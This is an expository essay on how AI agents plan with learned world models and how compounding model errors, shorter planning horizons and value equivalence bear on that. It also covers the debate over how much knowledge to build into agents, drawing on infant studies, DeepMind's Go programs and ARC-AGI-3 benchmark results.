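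Fleig-Goldstein replies that resource-rational models could reveal hidden features of the mind, and that the aim isn't to prove that people are optimal. Newton's successors compared the planets' motions with an idealized theory of gravity, and the discrepancies led them to details they had missed. This reply would answer the critics only where a newly proposed limit also explains results that researchers didn't use to find it. For example, a limit estimated from one anchoring experiment should predict how much anchoring occurs in another.

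### Thinking and experience as two kinds of evidence

Most of these models treat thinking as a way of choosing among plans whose values are fixed. *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* (Ilut and Valchev, 2024) treats thinking as a source of evidence about those values. The agent doesn't know how good each action is in each situation. It learns from the results of its past actions and from reasoning, which takes effort but can cover actions it has never taken. It combines the two kinds of evidence using Bayes' rule, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

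Suppose the robot has never tried the shortcut and expects it to take 40 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10. It simulates the trip and gets 31 minutes, with a standard error of 5. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives a new estimate of 32.8 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The robot has driven the main route many times and knows its average duration to within about a minute. An equally good simulation of that route would reduce the robot's uncertainty about it by only about 2%, so simulating the shortcut is a better use of computation.

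This may let the robot escape a learning trap, since it can discover by thinking that an option it has always avoided is worth trying. But in Ilut and Valchev's model, thinking also reduces the agent's uncertainty, and a less uncertain agent experiments less. If the reasoning is sound, the robot needs fewer experiments. In their basic set-up, the agent knows how its actions change its situation, and the hard part is working out what to do. But a robot that simulates trips on an inaccurate map may become more confident in a bad route and stop making the real trips that would have revealed the error.

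## Planning with a model that is partly wrong

A simulated trip can save the delivery robot a real one, but only if the simulation is accurate. Suppose the robot's model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong step makes the rest of the forecast wrong. A 10-step forecast is then entirely correct about 90% of the time (0.99^10), and a 100-step forecast about 37% of the time.

Lobel and Parr (2024) prove in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that if a model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step, its forecast for step $t$ and the truth still share at least $0.99^t$ of their probability. This bound is close to the worst case, since real errors sometimes cancel out.

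### From wrong predictions to wrong values

Planners usually give later rewards less weight. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less, so that the value of a policy is the expected sum

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its size, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts for 90%. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which serves as a measure of the planning horizon. It is 10 steps in the first case and 100 in the second.

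The simulation lemma limits how wrong a model can be about the value of a policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model has them right, and it misplaces at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability at each step. Then the true value $V$ and the model's estimate $\hat{V}$ satisfy

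$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The harm from wrong transition probabilities can grow with the square of the horizon. Putting probability on the wrong next state can make the forecast wrong about all the reward the robot could still earn, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The model can also make this mistake at every step, and the discounted number of steps is also $1/(1-\gamma)$. An error in the rewards does less harm because it affects only the step where it occurs.

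The table shows the limits for a model that misplaces 1% of the probability per step. The last column gives Lobel and Parr's improved limit.

| Discount factor | Most the robot could earn | Error allowed by the original lemma | Error allowed by the improved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The original lemma allows an impossible error in the last row because it keeps counting misplaced probability after the model has misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr count new errors only on the probability that is still in the right place. Their limit can't be lowered, because the error reaches it in some worlds. One example is a robot in a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, whose model predicts a 1% chance per step of dropping into a place that gives no reward.

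These limits apply to a policy chosen in advance. If the robot instead picks whichever policy looks best in its model, it can lose up to twice as much, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the robot picks.

### Why a strong planner finds flattering errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value. An estimate can be high because the plan is good or because the model overrates it, so the planner tends to favor plans with errors in that direction.

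Suppose the robot knows from long experience that its usual route takes 36 minutes. It also has a model that estimates the times of unfamiliar routes, all of which really take 40 minutes. The estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If the robot compares its usual route with one unfamiliar route, it wrongly switches 9% of the time. If it compares its usual route with ten, it switches 62% of the time, and with a hundred, it nearly always does. The lowest of a hundred estimates averages about 32.5 minutes, which is about 7.5 minutes less than the trip really takes.

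More computing power makes this robot perform worse, because it searches more of the places where its model may be wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation. A wide search and estimates that differ in reliability are enough to cause it.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI agents that write machine-learning programs. Running a program can take hours, so some agents have a language model predict which of two programs would score better. The search then treats the prediction as a measurement, so a wrong prediction can promote a bad program or discard a good one. A fast selector that picked the better program in 56% of pairs, slightly better than chance, lowered the final scores of all three agents tested.

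### Looking less far ahead

If errors grow with the planning horizon, a shorter horizon may give better results even when computation is unlimited. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and two actions. They estimated a model of each world from a small number of ten-step records of random behaviour and found the best policy in that model for various discount factors. They then scored each of these policies in the true world with a discount factor of 0.99.

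When performance was scored with a discount factor of 0.99, planning with a lower one worked better. With 5 to 50 records, the best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, which amounts to looking two or three steps ahead. It rose with more data.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as a limit on overfitting, which is fitting chance patterns in a small sample. With two actions in each of ten states, there are 1,024 possible policies. If the planner knows the rewards and counts only the immediate reward, the same policy is best whatever the model predicts about later states. As the discount factor approaches 1, at least 256 policies can come out best, depending on the predictions. A planner with a long horizon therefore has many more ways to choose a policy that looks best only because of errors in its data.

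They also prove a limit on the total loss. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $n$ observations of each action in each state, the loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

$\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the discount factor for scoring, $\gamma$ the one for planning, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which falls as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which rises with $\gamma$ and falls with more data. The formula explains the direction of the effect but not its size, since at $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ the first term alone is 98 out of a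 possible 100.

These random worlds also favour short horizons, because each action can lead to any of five states and the effects of a choice soon fade. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, take such structure into account. In their formula, a short horizon does little harm if the agent's actions barely change what happens next, or if it makes little difference which state the agent is in. They argue that short horizons may help even more when the agent sees only part of its world. By contrast, if a robot has to fetch a key now for a door it will reach in fifty steps, it would never fetch it with a three-step horizon. A short horizon can also keep an agent in a learning trap.

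Good prior knowledge can make longer plans worthwhile. *POMRL* (2022) reports that the best planning horizon grew when the learner gave more weight to a correct prior model, much as it did when the learner had more data.

Limited computation can have the same effect as limited data. In another test by Jiang and colleagues, the planner had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. An intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

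### Short forecasts and frequent replanning

An agent can still pursue a distant goal with short forecasts if it keeps starting them from real situations. It plans some steps ahead, carries out the first one or two, observes where it is and plans again. During training, it can run many short simulations, known as rollouts, from situations it has encountered.

With the 99% model, an average of 63% of the steps in a 100-step forecast are on track. If the robot checks its position and starts a new forecast every ten steps, the average rises to 95% with the same model, because its errors have less time to build up. The best interval also depends on how much computation replanning takes and how fast the world changes.

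Starting a simulation from real observations can make plans made in it more likely to work, according to a study described in The Decoder's article *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds*. The researchers trained language models to simulate several text-based environments. They then measured how often plans made in the simulation succeeded in the real environment, as a percentage of how often agents succeeded by acting there directly. On a simulated shopping site, this ratio averaged about 70%, but it rose to nearly 100% when the simulations began from real observations. In the more regular household and laboratory environments, it was above 90% without those observations.

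An agent can safely forecast further ahead in some places than in others. The robot may be able to predict an empty corridor fifty steps ahead but a busy lobby only three. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) therefore has the agent learn how much error builds up around each state and plan less far ahead where more builds up. This made learning more efficient in the paper's experiments.

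*Certified World Models* (2026) tries to calculate the planning depth from the model instead of tuning it by trial. It tests this on Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip above a line. With a learned model, results were best at a depth of 41 steps in one version and 78 in another, and plans of 164 steps or more never succeeded. The calculated depths were 82 and 156, about twice the best. They were accurate enough to rule out plans that were too long to succeed, but they didn't beat a tuned depth, and the paper calls its test inconclusive.

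Replanning corrects for errors in the robot's position but doesn't change its model. If its map wrongly shows a clear passage behind the kitchen, the robot drives there, finds a wall and plans again. Unless it also updates the map, it may turn round, get a few metres away and then choose the same passage again. Replanning also doesn't help once the robot has taken a step it can't undo.

### What a model has to get right

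Lobel and Parr's limit is exact, so better mathematics can't make the simulation lemma's guarantee much stronger. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from what designers train the model to get right.

Training a small model to predict everything can lead an agent that uses it to make bad decisions. Lee and colleagues give an example with two programs, A and B. A succeeds 80% of the time and B 30%. Each run also prints ten yes-or-no progress messages unrelated to success, which are "yes" 10% of the time for A and 90% for B. Suppose the model has only one number per program to predict all eleven results. The best fit is 16% for A and 85% for B, so an agent using the model always chooses B, the worse program. If the model had to predict only success, the agent would choose A. A larger model could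 predict success and the messages separately, so the error comes from using limited capacity on irrelevant details.

Christopher Grimm, André Barreto and colleagues defined what a planner needs in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a value to each state. A model with rewards $\hat{r}$ and transition probabilities $\hat{P}$ is value-equivalent to the world if, for every state $s$, every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$,

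$$\hat{r}_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}_\pi(s' \mid s)\,v(s') = r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\,v(s')$$

The model can be wrong about where the agent will go next as long as its errors don't change these sums. Suppose two lifts serve the robot's floor, and the east one comes first 70% of the time. A model that always predicts the east lift is wrong on three trips out of ten. But if both lifts take a minute and open onto the same hall, the model still gives every delivery route the right value. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero plans with a similar model, which learns to predict rewards, values and good moves but doesn't have to reproduce the board.

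The saving depends on the goals staying the same. If the owners ask the robot to keep out of the west lift, its model can't predict how often a route would break the rule. Adding policies and value functions to the two sets leaves fewer models that qualify, until only the true one does. A planner that searches policies outside $\Pi$ also loses the guarantee and may find policies whose value the model overestimates.

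Lee and colleagues' own system, ForeCritic, predicts only which of two programs will score higher. After training on 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run, it picked the better program in 79.4% of new pairs, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. It also cut the agents' average time per task by a factor of between 4.4 and 7.5, with scores about as good or better. But all 26 test tasks also appeared in its training data, and anyone who wanted to find the program that used the least memory would have to retrain it on different results.

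### When competence requires an accurate model

If narrow goals need only a partial model, an agent that can pursue many goals should need a fuller one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their theorem is partly an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one.

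The proof recovers probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose the door sticks and opens on 80% of pushes. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. If it turns left first, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times in the next 100 pushes. If it turns right first, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot turns right when $k$ is well below 80 and left when $k$ is well above it. We can infer the door's probability from the $k$ at which the robot switches, without looking inside the robot. Other goals let us infer the other transition probabilities in the same way.

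Suppose the agent can handle goals of up to $n$ successive sub-goals, and always succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If $P$ is a true transition probability and $\hat{P}$ is the one recovered from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the sticking door and $n = 101$, the error is at most 5.7 percentage points if the agent is perfect and 8 points if it succeeds half as often as it could. This maximum error shrinks as goals get longer. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode an accurate model if it is competent in this sense over long enough sequences.

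The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a step near the stairwell has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a fall, the permitted error at $n = 101$ is more than four times that chance, so an agent could stay within the permitted error without encoding the danger at all. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform its task perfectly even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

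The theorem assumes a finite, unchanging world in which the agent can see everything and reach any state from any other. The agent must also choose its actions without randomness and be competent at every goal of the given length, although the proof uses only some of those goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals. The models the researchers recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

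*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Its result covers agents that choose at random, if they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. It also covers agents that see only part of their world, even if every state looks the same to them.

That last result is possible because the goals in the proof refer to the true states, which the agent can reach without noticing. After its first choice, the agent can do no better than wander at random until it has reached the right state often enough. It only needs to know which of two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and may fail if the agent has to act quickly. The result therefore doesn't cover a robot whose owners judge it by its camera images or by how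 soon parcels arrive.

The goals in these proofs are also peculiar. Asking an agent to bet on how often a door will open is close to asking it for the probability, so it is less surprising that a competent agent must encode the answer. Cifuentes uses simpler goals that offer only two sequences, but these still involve repeating one transition many times. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem shows the information is in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

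An agent needs even more knowledge to cope with changes in what its actions do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat makes it colder. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that keeps succeeding after many such changes must encode what causes what, not just what follows what.

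### Good predictions from a wrong picture

Predicting well in familiar conditions is a much weaker test than the one in the theorem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Keyon Vafa and colleagues, 2024) shows this using networks similar to language models, trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, and they found valid routes between pairs of places absent from their training data.

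The researchers then checked whether the networks kept track of where the taxi was. A network that does should allow the same next turns after any two routes that end at the same junction, and should distinguish routes that end at different junctions. The networks often failed these tests, and the street map that best matched their output contained impossible streets. For a network trained on shortest routes, detours that forced it off its chosen route at 1% of turns cut the success rate from nearly 100% to less than 70%. A network trained on random drives coped far better, probably because its training data included what happens after unusual turns.

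This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies only to agents that are competent from every situation that can arise on the way to a goal. The networks were good at one kind of task on routes like those in their data. Detours tested them in some of the other situations and showed that their competence was narrower than their accuracy suggested.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a similar test on planets. A network learned to predict orbits in simulated solar systems very accurately, then received further training to predict the force on a planet. The formula that best fitted its force predictions was not Newton's law of gravity, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. This is good evidence that the network did not build on Newton's law when it learned the new task, but weaker evidence about what information the network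 contains, since the extra training may have failed to draw on it.

Ziming Liu and colleagues reply in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the failure came from how the network was set up. When they had it predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise during training, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted its input to the last few positions, it came to represent forces, as in Newton's theory. An ellipse predicts the path of an undisturbed planet, but predicting what happens when another body passes close by requires a model with forces. The network learned the more useful model because its designers had assumed that a planet's next move depends only on its recent motion.

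## How much knowledge to build in: evidence from people and machines

Designers could build in far more than an assumption about how planets move. They could include the ideas that hidden objects still exist and that other agents have goals, or they could build in very little and leave the rest to experience. Researchers have argued for decades about how much to build in, using evidence from infants, animals and game-playing programs.

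### The case for a rich starting model

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that human learning begins with a few specialised systems, which she calls core knowledge. In a 2007 summary, she and Katherine Kinzler list four systems, for objects, agents and their goals, number, and space, and possibly a fifth for social partners. The system for objects leads infants to expect that an object will move as a connected whole, follow an unbroken path and affect other objects only by touching them. Each expectation rules out many hypotheses about what an infant is seeing.

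Infants have already had some experience by the time psychologists can test them, so newly hatched animals provide cleaner evidence of built-in knowledge. In 1995 Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks with a triangle partly covered by a bar. The chicks later preferred a whole triangle to one with the covered part missing, although they had never seen that part.

Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that machines need similar "start-up software", including a basic grasp of physics and of other minds. They took no position on whether infants are born with it or learn it very early. One of their examples is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind network trained on about 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as much as a professional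 tester who had practised for two hours. Later networks came close to the tester's score but still needed far more practice. A person could also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the network would need retraining.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists ten things that designers might build in, including ways to represent objects, causes, sets and paths, and to distinguish an individual from its kind. If nearly every environment an agent will meet contains lasting objects, making the agent discover them for itself wastes data.

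### The case for general methods

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, takes the opposite side in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He writes that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler programs then overtook theirs by using much more computation for search and learning. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so general methods improve without new ideas, while a program's expert knowledge grows only when experts add to it. Sutton concludes that designers should build in methods for discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

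The pattern is real, but his examples are all problems where data or simulated practice became plentiful. They are less informative about a robot that makes a few hundred trips in its working life.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Sutton extended the argument to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think learning from human data limits a system to roughly what people already know. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then produced some 100 million more by trial and error. Silver and Sutton add that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and would have needed to test its ideas against the world to do better.

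Khurram Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, published in 2024, is that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its world, so it can never hold a final, correct model of it. They argue that faster computers don't close the gap, because they also make the rest of the world more complicated.

A small agent may have to keep adjusting even if its world never changes. Suppose the delivery robot can store only one estimate of how often doors are unlocked. It works alternate months in the east wing, where 90% of doors are unlocked, and the west wing, where 10% are. If it averages all its experience, its estimate settles near 50%, which doesn't help it predict whether a particular door is unlocked. If it keeps only its latest observation and expects each door to be like the last, it is right 82% of the time within either wing. A robot that could store a separate estimate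 for each wing could be right 90% of the time and, once it had learned both, would not need to keep adjusting them.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the design problem as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. The memory limit in the robot example is arbitrary, and a designer could remove it by adding memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) tries to do without such limits by treating the agent as a small program running inside the same computer as its world. It proves that such an agent is constrained whatever its capacity, because its situation is equivalent to seeing only part of a world with infinitely many states.

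The same paper proposes a measure called interactivity, which is an agent's ability to keep changing its behaviour by learning new predictions. It measures whether an agent is still learning, which could differ from whether it does anything useful. An agent might presumably score well by endlessly inventing new patterns of movement without delivering any parcels.

### Taking the familiar clues out of a video game

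Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's expectations help them play. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions that disguised different parts of the game but kept the same underlying structure and shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

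| Version | Average time to finish, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Screen on its side, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 |
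| Disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved almost at random. Many gave up, so the researchers had to raise the pay, and the 20-minute average probably understates how hard this version was.

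To check whether the disguised games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement-learning agent that had no knowledge of keys or ladders. Its performance hardly changed, except that it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this exception to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image and so has a built-in assumption that things that look alike are alike. People finished the undisguised small game in about 3,000 key presses, while the agent needed about 4 million.

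Dubey and colleagues rank the expectation that distinct objects are worth exploring as the most important, followed by the expectation that similar things behave alike. They note that infants acquire these ideas in the same order. The order of the top two is less certain than it looks, because each version of the game removed more than one clue. The decoys added 3.4 minutes to the plain-block version, and varying the platforms and ladders added 2.9 minutes to the disguised-space version.

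The experiment is strong evidence that a rich starting model speeds up learning. But the players were adults who had seen keys, spikes and probably many other games, so it can't show how much of that model was innate.

A second small game had the opposite result. It showed a robot, a princess and some empty space with rewards hidden in it. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Because the players acted on their assumption, they never collected the evidence against it, as in the learning traps with beekeepers.

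### What evolution fixes and what it leaves to learning

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated evolution and learning together in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each of their 1,000 organisms has 20 switches, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations is useful. A gene can fix a switch correctly, fix it wrongly or leave it open for the organism to set. In the first generation, on average, half the switches are open, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. During its life, an organism tries up to 1,000 random combinations of its open switches and stops if it finds the useful one. The sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it is likely to have. The offspring inherit its genes, including those that leave switches open, but not what it learned.

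Without learning, natural selection would rarely have a fitter organism to favor. An organism with 19 correct switches would do no better than one with none, and a random generation of 1,000 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the right combination. With learning, an organism can find that combination if none of its fixed switches is wrong and it doesn't have too many open ones. The chance that at least one organism in the first generation succeeds is about 43%. A successful organism's genes then spread, and later organisms that start with more switches correctly fixed succeed sooner.

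In the simulation, wrong fixed switches died out quickly and correct ones became common, but many switches stayed open. Hinton and Nowlan's scoring rule helps to explain why. It gives an organism between 1 and 20 points, which set its relative chance of becoming a parent. For an organism with no wrong switches, the average works out as follows:

| Switches left open | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.3 |
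| 10 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 19.8 |
| 0 | 20.0 |

Reducing the number of open switches from ten to five more than doubles the score, but reducing it from five to zero adds only 3%. Evolution therefore strongly favors building in what would take too long to learn, but only weakly favors building in what can be learned in a few tries.

The model is deliberately extreme. Only one setting of the switches is useful, that setting never changes, and organisms learn by guessing at random. If the right position of some switches varied from one generation to the next, organisms with those switches fixed would often have them in the wrong position, and leaving them open to learning would be much more valuable. The simulation gives some support to both camps, since it favours innate structure for stable facts that are hard to learn, and learning from experience for the rest.

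### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind removed human knowledge step by step over a series of game-playing programs. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to imitate human players from about 30 million positions and then improved by playing itself.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. AlphaZero, announced later that year, used one method for Go, chess and shogi. It also dropped the assumption, used in training AlphaGo Zero, that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference. MuZero (2019) planned with a model it had learned instead of the rules.

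| Program | Learned from human games | Knew the rules when planning | Used tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero | No | Only which moves were legal in the current position | Yes |

Marcus objected that these programs were far from blank slates. Their designers had built in Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. They had also given the networks a board-shaped input and convolution.

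DeepMind's tests support Marcus about search. The full AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated that much lower would be expected to win about one game in 200,000. But none of the structure Marcus identifies is human knowledge of how to play Go well, and the programs became stronger when DeepMind removed such knowledge.

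AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator, which few agents have. The rules of the game provided it, so they could play millions of games using only computation. MuZero didn't need the rules for planning, but it still practised on real games that a computer could run as often as necessary.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an agent can learn how an unfamiliar world works by acting in it. The player sees coloured grids of 64 by 64 squares and has a few possible inputs. Nobody tells the player what the objects represent, what the inputs do or what completes a level (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). François Chollet, who started the ARC series, designed the games to require only core knowledge, with no language or outside facts (Chollet, 2026).

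People without instructions solved all 135 environments, while every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The human result doesn't necessarily mean that every player solved every environment. The models' scores also depend on efficiency. To score each completed level, the benchmark divides the number of actions a good first-time human player needed by the number the model used, then squares the result. A model that solved every level with twice as many actions as the human would score 25%.

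Scores then rose very quickly. The figures between March and July come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the one for Claude Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the last from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Time in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Between March and July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
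| Between March and July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

(In March, a level's score could not exceed 100%, while *VISTA* (2026), from October, describes a maximum of 115%. A difference of that size can't explain the rise.)

On the same day in September, ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The two results come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what information it keeps. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

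The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the other. Reducing the setting to medium cut the Standard score to 38.6% but made almost no difference with the other harness. Astra apparently had little trouble working out the games as long as it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed old context.

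Built-in knowledge of one game may be useless in another, unlike a better memory, which helps in any game that takes many moves. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a harness that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The models' prior knowledge from training is harder to identify. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and hasn't explained the improvement. The Decoder suggests that practice on similar puzzles could account for part of it. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Similarly, the expectations of Dubey's players helped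 them with the key but led them to miss the hidden rewards.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which suggests that a machine doesn't need hand-built modules for objects and space to learn such games efficiently. But the result doesn't show that a machine can do this from experience of the games alone, because Astra started with everything it had learned in training.

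The result also doesn't test the big world hypothesis. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites ARC Prize's organisers, who point out that the puzzles are closed and deterministic and don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Each game has a small set of exact rules, so an agent can find a final, correct model of it. Javed and Sutton think this is impossible in a big world.

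### Where the two sides really disagree

Part of this dispute is about words. Marcus counts tree search and convolution as innate structure. Sutton recommends building in search and learning, and *The Bitter Lesson* mentions with approval that modern vision networks use convolution. Sutton can therefore describe AlphaZero as a success for general methods, and Marcus can describe it as proof that innate structure matters, without the two disagreeing about how it works. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner needs some assumptions, so "learning from scratch" can only mean starting with few assumptions or very general ones.

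These words are even harder to apply to language models. Designers build in almost nothing about objects or people, but pretraining on human text gives the models an enormous imported prior. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.

The disagreement is partly about where an agent's assumptions should come from. A designer can write them, evolution or human text can provide them, or the agent can form them from its own experience. The answer depends on how hard that experience is to gather. Dubey's learning agent needed over a thousand times as many actions as a person, which is tolerable in a simulator but impractical for a delivery robot that has to drive every trip. Silver and Sutton expect long-lived agents to learn models of the world and plan with them, which would reduce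 the amount of experience they need. But an agent still has to survive and be useful while it learns such a model.

The two sides also disagree about how much of the starting model should remain open to revision. People who played with reversed arrow keys got evidence against their wrong expectation with every key press, and they finished only about a minute later than the others. In the princess game, players' first action based on their false belief ended their chance to correct it. Even for the same kind of learner, errors in a rich prior can therefore be easy to correct in one setting and very harmful in another.

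Many current agents have less opportunity to revise what they start with. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) notes that designers typically train an agent, stop its learning and deploy it with a fixed policy. Building in core knowledge doesn't require learning to stop. Spelke's systems are starting points, and in Susan Carey's account of counting, children go beyond two of them to learn exact numbers. A designer could likewise give the robot a strong belief that walls are solid and still let it learn that some have doors.

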